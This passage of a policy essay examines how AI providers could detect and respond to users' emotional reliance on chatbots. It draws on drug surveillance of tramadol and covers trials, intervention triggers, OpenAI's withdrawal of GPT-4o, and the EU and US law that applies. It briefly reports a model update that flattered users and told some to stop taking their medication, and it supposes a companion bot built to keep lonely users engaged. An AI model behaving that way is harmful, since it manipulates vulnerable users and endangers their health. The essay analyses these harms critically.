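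An afternoon's outage is too short for this test, and a change that reaches every user on the same day leaves no comparison group. A provider could learn much more from an outage that affected only some regions, or from releasing a new version to randomly chosen users first. It would then need to survey both groups about their sleep, their mood and the people they had seen.

### What a provider could randomise

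In drug safety, a signal that survives review often leads to a new trial or to a cohort study, which compares people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. AI providers can run trials more easily than drug companies because they can change a product for a random group of users in minutes, but it is difficult to decide which changes are fair to those users.

The timing of break reminders is a good candidate for an experiment. A provider could randomize whether a reminder appears after 30, 60 or 90 minutes of continuous conversation. Nobody knows which is best, so the provider wouldn't knowingly give anyone worse treatment, and users can ignore the reminder. The provider could also vary how often a model suggests calling a friend, or compare default tones it already offers. It should not make a model more clingy for half its lonely users, withhold crisis information from a control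 group, or take away someone's AI companion without warning.

These experiments have to last longer than most product tests. The warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would have looked like a clear improvement in a one-day test, because their appeal faded and attachment grew only over the following weeks. The provider also has to ask users how they are, because a user who sends fewer messages may have gone out with friends or switched to another chatbot.

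A provider could also invite randomly chosen users to take a two-week break and compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. Suppose a break reduces loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, but only one in ten people accept the invitation. The average difference between the groups is then a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the provider would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A university couldn't recruit that many people, but they would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

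### Harms too rare for a trial

None of the trials above could have detected a severe harm that affects very few people. Suppose emotional use of a chatbot causes a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000. The arithmetic used for drug trials also gives the chance that a chatbot trial includes at least one such case.

| Users in the trial | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 109 (about one condition of the MIT trial) | 0.01 | 1% |
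| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

If emotional use of chatbots caused psychotic episodes in 1 in 10,000 users, a trial of 1,000 people would have no cases about nine times out of ten. Yet the same risk would mean 10,000 psychotic episodes if 100 million people used chatbots this way.

As with drugs, a single case wouldn't establish whether emotional use causes harm. If one person in 10,000 would normally develop psychosis during the trial and emotional use doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is ten times the number that Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated for a drug that doubles the rate of a one-in-1,000 event. The trial would also have to last long enough for the harm to develop and include people vulnerable to it, whom an ethics committee might well want to exclude.

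For harms this rare, drug researchers often use a case-control study, which works backwards from the harm. Researchers could recruit people admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode and similar people admitted for something unrelated, such as a broken leg, then ask both groups for their chatbot histories. If 10% of the comparison group were heavy emotional users and such use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 280 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect.

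This brings back the original problem, because someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more as a result. The dates in chat histories could help show which came first. If heavy use usually began months before relatives or doctors first noticed symptoms, the illness would be a less likely explanation for the use. If heavy use began afterwards, the chatbot could hardly have started the illness, though it might still have made it worse.

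## When a newly detected use should trigger intervention

Someone has to decide what to do about a new use long before a case-control study can show whether it is dangerous. Ideally, that person works from a trigger, a condition set in advance that requires someone to investigate or intervene. In the risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it has identified any particular risk. An AI provider can't write a rule for a use nobody has thought of, but it can decide beforehand how much growth in a new use, or how serious a suspected harm, will require it to act.

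### From a warning letter to withdrawal

Once drug regulators have assessed a signal, they usually have options between doing nothing and banning the drug. They can ask the manufacturer for more data, add a warning to the label, write to doctors, narrow the approved uses, suspend sales or, as a last resort, withdraw the drug.

The opioid painkiller tramadol, which went on sale in the United States as Ultram in 1995, has been through several of these steps. According to Pink Sheet's *In Brief*, the manufacturer wrote to doctors in March 1996 about 115 cases of abuse, withdrawal or overdose and 83 cases of seizures. *Seizures Following Single-Dose Intravenous Tramadol for Postsurgical Pain* describes the stronger label warnings that followed, including one in 2010 about overdose, addiction and suicide. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014) made tramadol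 a controlled drug, which limited each prescription to five refills within six months. The label later gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and FDA required a programme to reduce the risks of the drug, which is still on sale.

Regulators need better evidence to limit refills than to send doctors a letter. A letter hardly inconveniences patients, but refill limits inconvenience everyone who takes the drug, including the great majority who never misuse it.

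### The tramadol programme

In 1994, FDA's advisers expected abuse of tramadol to be rare and recommended selling it without the legal controls that apply to most opioids. They also considered that doctors often undertreat pain and are less willing to prescribe controlled drugs (Adams, Breiner and colleagues, 2006, *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone*). In return, the advisers wanted an independent steering committee to watch for abuse. If the committee found high rates, it could immediately recommend controls to FDA (Senay, Adams and colleagues, 2003, *Physical dependence on Ultram® (tramadol hydrochloride)*).

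The committee therefore had a question to answer, a measure to use and the power to act before Ultram was first prescribed. *A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse* (Cicero, Adams and colleagues, 1999) defines the measure as the number of abuse cases each month per 100,000 patients prescribed the drug. The committee could compare this rate with European experience, which was about 1.5 cases per 100,000.

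Oncology NEWS International's *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol* reports that the committee actively sought out cases. It recruited 150 informants, such as directors of methadone clinics, read online discussion groups for recreational drug users, and tracked sales down to the postcode. By 1996 it knew of 75 cases, 13 of them in Atlanta. Its members went there and found that well-meaning doctors had given tramadol to patients with a history of opiate abuse because they believed it was non-addictive. The committee told the manufacturer's local sales staff to make clear to doctors that the drug had "low abuse, not no abuse potential". Reports from Atlanta then fell sharply. The number might have fallen anyway, since there were only 13 cases and the committee had chosen Atlanta for its high count, but the response was inexpensive and aimed at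 the cause.

The reported national rate of tramadol abuse peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients in the first 18 months, then fell below one. Of the people involved, 97% had a history of substance abuse. Cicero and colleagues concluded that the figures supported leaving tramadol uncontrolled. Cicero, Inciardi and colleagues (2005) sent quarterly questionnaires to 309 drug abuse experts and 100 police agencies, and still found very little abuse after cheaper generic versions arrived.

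### What the committee's measure missed

Other evidence was less reassuring. In 2005, doctors and others petitioned the government to control tramadol. The *Citizen Petition* (2019) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants even stricter controls, cites the figures that the government later relied on. The number of Americans who had ever used tramadol non-medically rose from 994,000 in 2002 to 2.6 million in 2011, and deaths involving it in Florida rose from 106 in 2003 to 235 in 2008. The number of people who have ever misused a drug seldom falls, and doctors were prescribing more tramadol, so these figures don't prove that the risk per patient had grown. But they show that there could be a lot of misuse even when the rate of reported cases was very low.

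The health department recommended controls in September 2010, and they took effect in August 2014, almost nine years after the petitions.

One weakness was that the committee could count only cases that someone noticed and reported. According to a clinical review published by MDedge, these cases came from unrepresentative samples of the people taking tramadol. The committee's own study of chronic pain patients shows how much the counting method matters. Adams and colleagues enrolled 11,352 patients and interviewed them up to nine times over a year. Of those on tramadol, 2.7% (2,700 per 100,000) met the study's definition of abuse at least once.

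Most of that gap can't be hidden abuse, because 2.5% of patients taking ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs, which have almost no potential for abuse, also met the definition. For hydrocodone, a stronger opioid, the figure was 4.9%. The researchers had designed the questionnaire to compare drugs, not to diagnose people. An AI provider could similarly give the same questionnaire about reliance to people who use a chatbot for company and people who use one only for coding. It would need the second group to learn how many people sound dependent on any product they use daily.

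The committee's trigger also depended on abuse, but abuse was not the only problem. Withdrawal symptoms made up nearly 40% of all adverse events reported with Ultram, according to Senay and colleagues. Woody, Senay and colleagues (2003) found in *An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram* that many of these patients showed no sign of abuse. People could take tramadol exactly as prescribed and still feel ill when they stopped. An AI provider would make the same mistake if its triggers covered only rule-breaking.

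### Criteria and a ladder of responses

A provider can consider how fast a use is growing, how severe the harm is and how vulnerable the users are when deciding which uses to investigate. These factors also matter when the provider decides what to do, along with whether the harm can be undone, how strong the evidence is that the use causes it, and what people would lose if the provider intervened.

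Harms differ in how reversible they are. A person can recover from a month of bad sleep and can rebuild some lost friendships, though perhaps not all of them, but a suicide is irreversible. Fast growth leaves less time to investigate and makes later intervention more painful, since more people will have built their evenings around the chatbot. Several similar reports of harm are stronger evidence than a growing cluster, and an experiment or a good comparison is stronger than either. How much users would lose from an intervention depends on their alternatives. A widower with no one else to talk to would lose more than a student in a hall of residence.

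| Response | When to use it | Example for emotional reliance | Cost if the use is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer measurement | The use is growing and a serious harm is plausible | Count people who have emotional conversations six days a week, and survey some of them | Staff time and a little privacy |
| Targeted testing | Similar reports arrive, or there is a plausible way the model could cause harm | Simulate months of nightly conversations | Staff time and computing |
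| Changed model behaviour | Tests or reports show the model making things worse | Stop the model from encouraging users to stay in; add break reminders | Slightly worse conversations for many people |
| Limits for some users | The harm is severe and concentrated in a group the provider can identify | Limit session length for teenagers | Some people lose a use that was helping them |
| Rollback or removal | The harm is severe, the evidence points to a model version, and milder steps are too slow or have failed | Restore an earlier version | Everyone loses the model, and those who rely on it may be distressed |

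A provider shouldn't always escalate one step at a time. If a new version tells people to stop taking their medication, the provider should restore the old one first and investigate afterwards, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. Dai and colleagues give a similar example for their reporting system, in which reports show that the newest model is dangerously flattering, and OpenAI restores the previous one and examines why its tests missed the fault.

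A useful trigger specifies a numerical threshold, a deadline and a person responsible for acting. For instance, if the share of users who have emotional conversations six days a week rises by half within three months, the head of safety must survey a sample of them within 30 days and publish the resulting decision. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* recommends setting thresholds according to each application's risk, so a rise by half would be a sensible trigger for companionship but not for writing retirement poems.

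### Weighting incidents by vulnerability

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes an escalation scheme that weights each finding by how vulnerable the user is and ignores the raw number of incidents. The five factors are how well the user understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning a skill that the system performs for them, how much damage they could do by acting on its mistakes, and how likely the system is to replace human company.

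They then identify which factors are raised at each of six stages of life. For teenagers, these are difficulty stopping, unfinished learning and the replacement of human company. People over 65 have four of the five factors raised, more than any other group. One serious incident involving a confused pensioner who controls her own savings would therefore trigger escalation at once, while many incidents involving less vulnerable people might not. The finding would go to the company, the regulator for that sector and the national cybersecurity body.

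This is an improvement on counting, because a count would give a teenager in crisis the same weight as an annoyed programmer. But Williams and Scurrell give no weights or thresholds, so two people applying the scheme could easily disagree about the same incident. They also acknowledge that the factors are hypotheses that still need testing. Age is also a crude guide to emotional reliance, since the scheme places a 40-year-old with a history of psychosis in the life stage with only one raised factor, the power to act on mistakes.

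The scheme also works poorly for slow harms. If a thousand people each saw their friends a little less, no single incident would be serious enough to escalate. Williams and Scurrell seem aware of this, because elsewhere in the paper they urge regulators to add up low-severity signals. A provider would need one rule for a single grave case and another for many mild ones.

### What a three-month wait costs

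Suppose 100,000 people have taken up a new use of a chatbot. There is a 20% chance that the use is harmful, and if it is, it seriously harms 1% of its users each month. An investigation will take three months. If the provider changes nothing in the meantime:

expected harms = 0.20 × 100,000 × 0.01 × 3 = 600

Waiting has an 80% chance of harming nobody and a 20% chance of harming 3,000 people, which gives an expected total of 600. If the number of users doubled every month, the expected total would be 1,400. Even without growth, each week cut from the investigation would prevent about 46 expected harms, so a faster investigation is worth paying for.

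Blocking the use immediately would avoid those harms. But if the use is harmless, 100,000 people would lose it for three months:

expected loss = 0.80 × 100,000 × 3 = 240,000 months of one person's use

Blocking therefore costs 400 months of harmless use for each serious harm it prevents. That seems a fair price for preventing a suicide attempt, but not for preventing a month of bad sleep. (The price is closer to 500 months if most people would benefit from the use even though it harms a few.)

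Suppose that break reminders would prevent 30% of the harm and eliminate 2% of the benefit. Over three months, they would prevent 180 expected harms and eliminate 4,800 months of use, or about 27 months per harm prevented. Going from reminders to a complete block would prevent the other 420 expected harms, but would eliminate about 560 more months of use for each one. The provider should start with the reminders because they prevent more harm for each month of use lost.

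The same assumptions show how likely the use must be to be harmful before each step is worthwhile.

| Months of harmless use that one serious harm outweighs | Chance of harm needed to justify reminders | Chance of harm needed to justify blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 1% |

Weak evidence can therefore justify a step with minor drawbacks, and for the worst harms it can justify one with major drawbacks. The 30% and 2% are guesses, and a provider would have to test its reminders to find the real figures. It would also have to use its own judgment to value a month of companionship, since no formula can determine that.

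Reminders are also easier to undo than a block. If the investigation finds no harm, the provider can switch them off the same day. After a three-month block, some people will have moved to another service, and the provider will have collected no new evidence about the use it was investigating.

### Fifty false alarms a week

The calculation assumes that someone has already picked out the right use. A provider that tests 1,000 harmless clusters of conversations for unusual growth every week, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, will get about 50 false alarms a week, or 2,600 a year. If each takes an analyst a day to check, the provider needs ten full-time analysts just to dismiss them.

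If there are also ten harmful clusters, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one, eight of the week's 58 alerts will be real. Analysts will probably start to skim the alerts because about six in seven will be false.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about one false alarm a week, but the test would then detect only about three of the ten harmful clusters. Requiring an alert two weeks in a row would be better, though it adds a week's delay. If the weeks are independent, this gives 2.5 false alarms a week and still detects about six of the ten. The weeks won't be fully independent, because a news story can raise a cluster's traffic for two weeks.

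Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once. One option is to limit the expected share of alerts that are false, so that analysts know roughly how much of their time will go to false alarms. They also test whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, because a tiny decline can be statistically significant without mattering to any patient. Their paper covers models that predict diagnoses and risks, but both ideas apply to chatbots too. A margin is useful there because a provider with millions of conversations will find that nearly every cluster has grown or shrunk a little. Always-valid tests, like the one in PuLSE, address the separate problem of false alarms from checking the same cluster week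 after week.

Because an alert about growth contains no information about harm, it should oblige someone to look more closely but never change the product automatically.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI took these steps in an odd order. By the summer of 2025 it had studied emotional use and rolled back one flattering update. On 4 August it announced break reminders, one of the mildest measures. Three days later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, which is about the most drastic. It did this because GPT-5 was meant to replace the older models, not to protect anyone from emotional reliance. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days.

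OpenAI took the milder measures afterwards. It introduced parental controls in September and updated GPT-5 in October. It estimated that the update cut replies that fell short of its standard on emotional reliance by about 80%. That estimate covers the model's replies, so it doesn't show that 80% fewer people became reliant.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in October, it is about 800,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users no longer had the option.

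Doctors would not normally stop an opioid abruptly. Senay and colleagues describe patients who had withdrawal symptoms after suddenly stopping tramadol, and some who had them after only reducing the dose. A chatbot has no such chemical effect, but a provider retiring a model people rely on could also make the change gradually. It could give several months' notice, let people try the replacement alongside the old model, and help them keep their conversations. A longer notice period prolongs exposure to the model, so this would be wrong if the model were putting people in immediate danger. OpenAI had already kept GPT-4o available for six months after restoring it, so another month or two would have added relatively little risk.

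### Acting early or waiting

The case of GPT-4o is one of the better arguments for acting early. By August 2025, people had been talking to it for 15 months. If OpenAI had changed how the model responded to lonely users in the autumn of 2024, when posts about emotional reliance were already growing on Reddit, the change would have upset fewer people because fewer would have been attached to the old manner. Waiting for proof is also a problem when a harm develops slowly, because the proof comes from people who have already been harmed.

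But many people say these conversations help them, and the trials so far have found little average harm over a few weeks. An adult who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evening doesn't owe its provider an explanation. If the provider treats his habit as a symptom, he may hide it or move to a companion app that does no testing. In 1994, FDA's advisers similarly feared that controls on tramadol would leave people in pain. A World Health Organization committee reviewed tramadol in 2018 and chose to keep it under surveillance without international controls, as *A Systematic Review of Laboratory Evidence for the Abuse Potential of Tramadol* reports, although Egypt and other African countries were facing serious abuse.

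It can be hard to tell whether a restriction has pushed people towards something else. Public Citizen argues that doctors switched to tramadol when the government tightened controls on hydrocodone in 2014. In the California figures it cites, tramadol prescriptions rose from 0.2 to 9.9 per 100 residents. But the 0.2 figure can't be right, because tramadol was already among the most prescribed opioids in the country. State databases probably began to count it only when it became a controlled drug that year. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it changed a model and its classifier in the same month.

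Providers can intervene while respecting users' autonomy, for example with a break reminder that users can ignore. They should announce changes to a model's personality, because users can't ignore a change they haven't been told about. The argument from autonomy against intervening is weaker for children, for people in a psychotic crisis, and where the product has shaped what people want, as when flattery makes them keener to return. These considerations favour taking early steps that users can decline, and requiring much stronger evidence before removing something that adults say helps them.

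### Who should decide

A provider can act fastest, but it also profits from heavy use. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies are structurally incapable of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves. They want formally accredited outside evaluators, financially independent of the company and with an enforceable duty to report, in place before a system is released.

The tramadol committee sat outside the company and could go straight to FDA, but the manufacturer funded its work. Inciardi and colleagues (2006) disclose in *The diversion of Ultram, Ultracet, and generic tramadol HCL* that they were paid consultants to the manufacturer. That doesn't mean they softened their findings, but it left the public less able to tell whether abuse was rare or the committee was looking in the wrong places. As a check, FDA (1998) asked its advisers in a notice to evaluate the committee's effectiveness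 and consider the evidence for controlling the drug.

Regulators can compel a company to act, but they can be slow, as the nine years between the tramadol petitions and the controls show. They can move quickly if they already have a suitable power. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used data law to issue an emergency order restricting Replika's use of personal data, so it didn't need a law about companion chatbots. Williams and Scurrell cite the case as an example of a chatbot without age checks.

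Dividing the work would make sense. The provider should have to measure, test and adjust its model within fixed deadlines. An independent auditor with access to the provider's data could announce when the provider had ignored a trigger. A regulator would keep the power to order limits on the model or its withdrawal. For emotional reliance, this should be a health or consumer regulator, because it is hard to see how the national cybersecurity bodies in Williams and Scurrell's scheme would handle such a case.

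### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive duties, but they largely do not cover emotional reliance, because keeping someone company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release. They must also report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, once they have established that the system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 for a death. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. Williams and Scurrell would extend them to some companionship uses by treating AI aimed at older or impaired people as high-risk by default.

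Under separate rules, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, and must report serious incidents. These duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to act on a new use before it hurts anyone. A provider that found millions of people becoming dependent on its model would struggle to argue that harm to public health was unforeseeable. But the Act doesn't require providers to search for new uses, and a use that affects 100,000 people might not count as systemic.

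The Act also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the ban can apply before the harm occurs. However, the system must distort someone's behaviour. The ban would therefore cover a companion chatbot designed to stop lonely pensioners from leaving, but probably not an ordinary chatbot they like.

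In the United States, New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts and, for users known to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. It covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots, so it probably applies to ChatGPT. It also allows people injured by an operator's violation to sue.

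These protections apply before a particular user comes to harm, but only against dangers legislators already knew about. Neither law requires a company to look for new uses or to investigate when one grows. California's separate law on the most powerful models, SB 53, addresses catastrophes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Williams and Scurrell cite SB 53 and the AI Act as examples of laws with reporting thresholds so high that official counts will miss most harm. Emotional reliance affects people one at a time, so it could harm thousands without producing an incident of that size.

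From July 2027, California will also require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be useful, but it will not include someone who gradually stops seeing friends and never mentions suicide.
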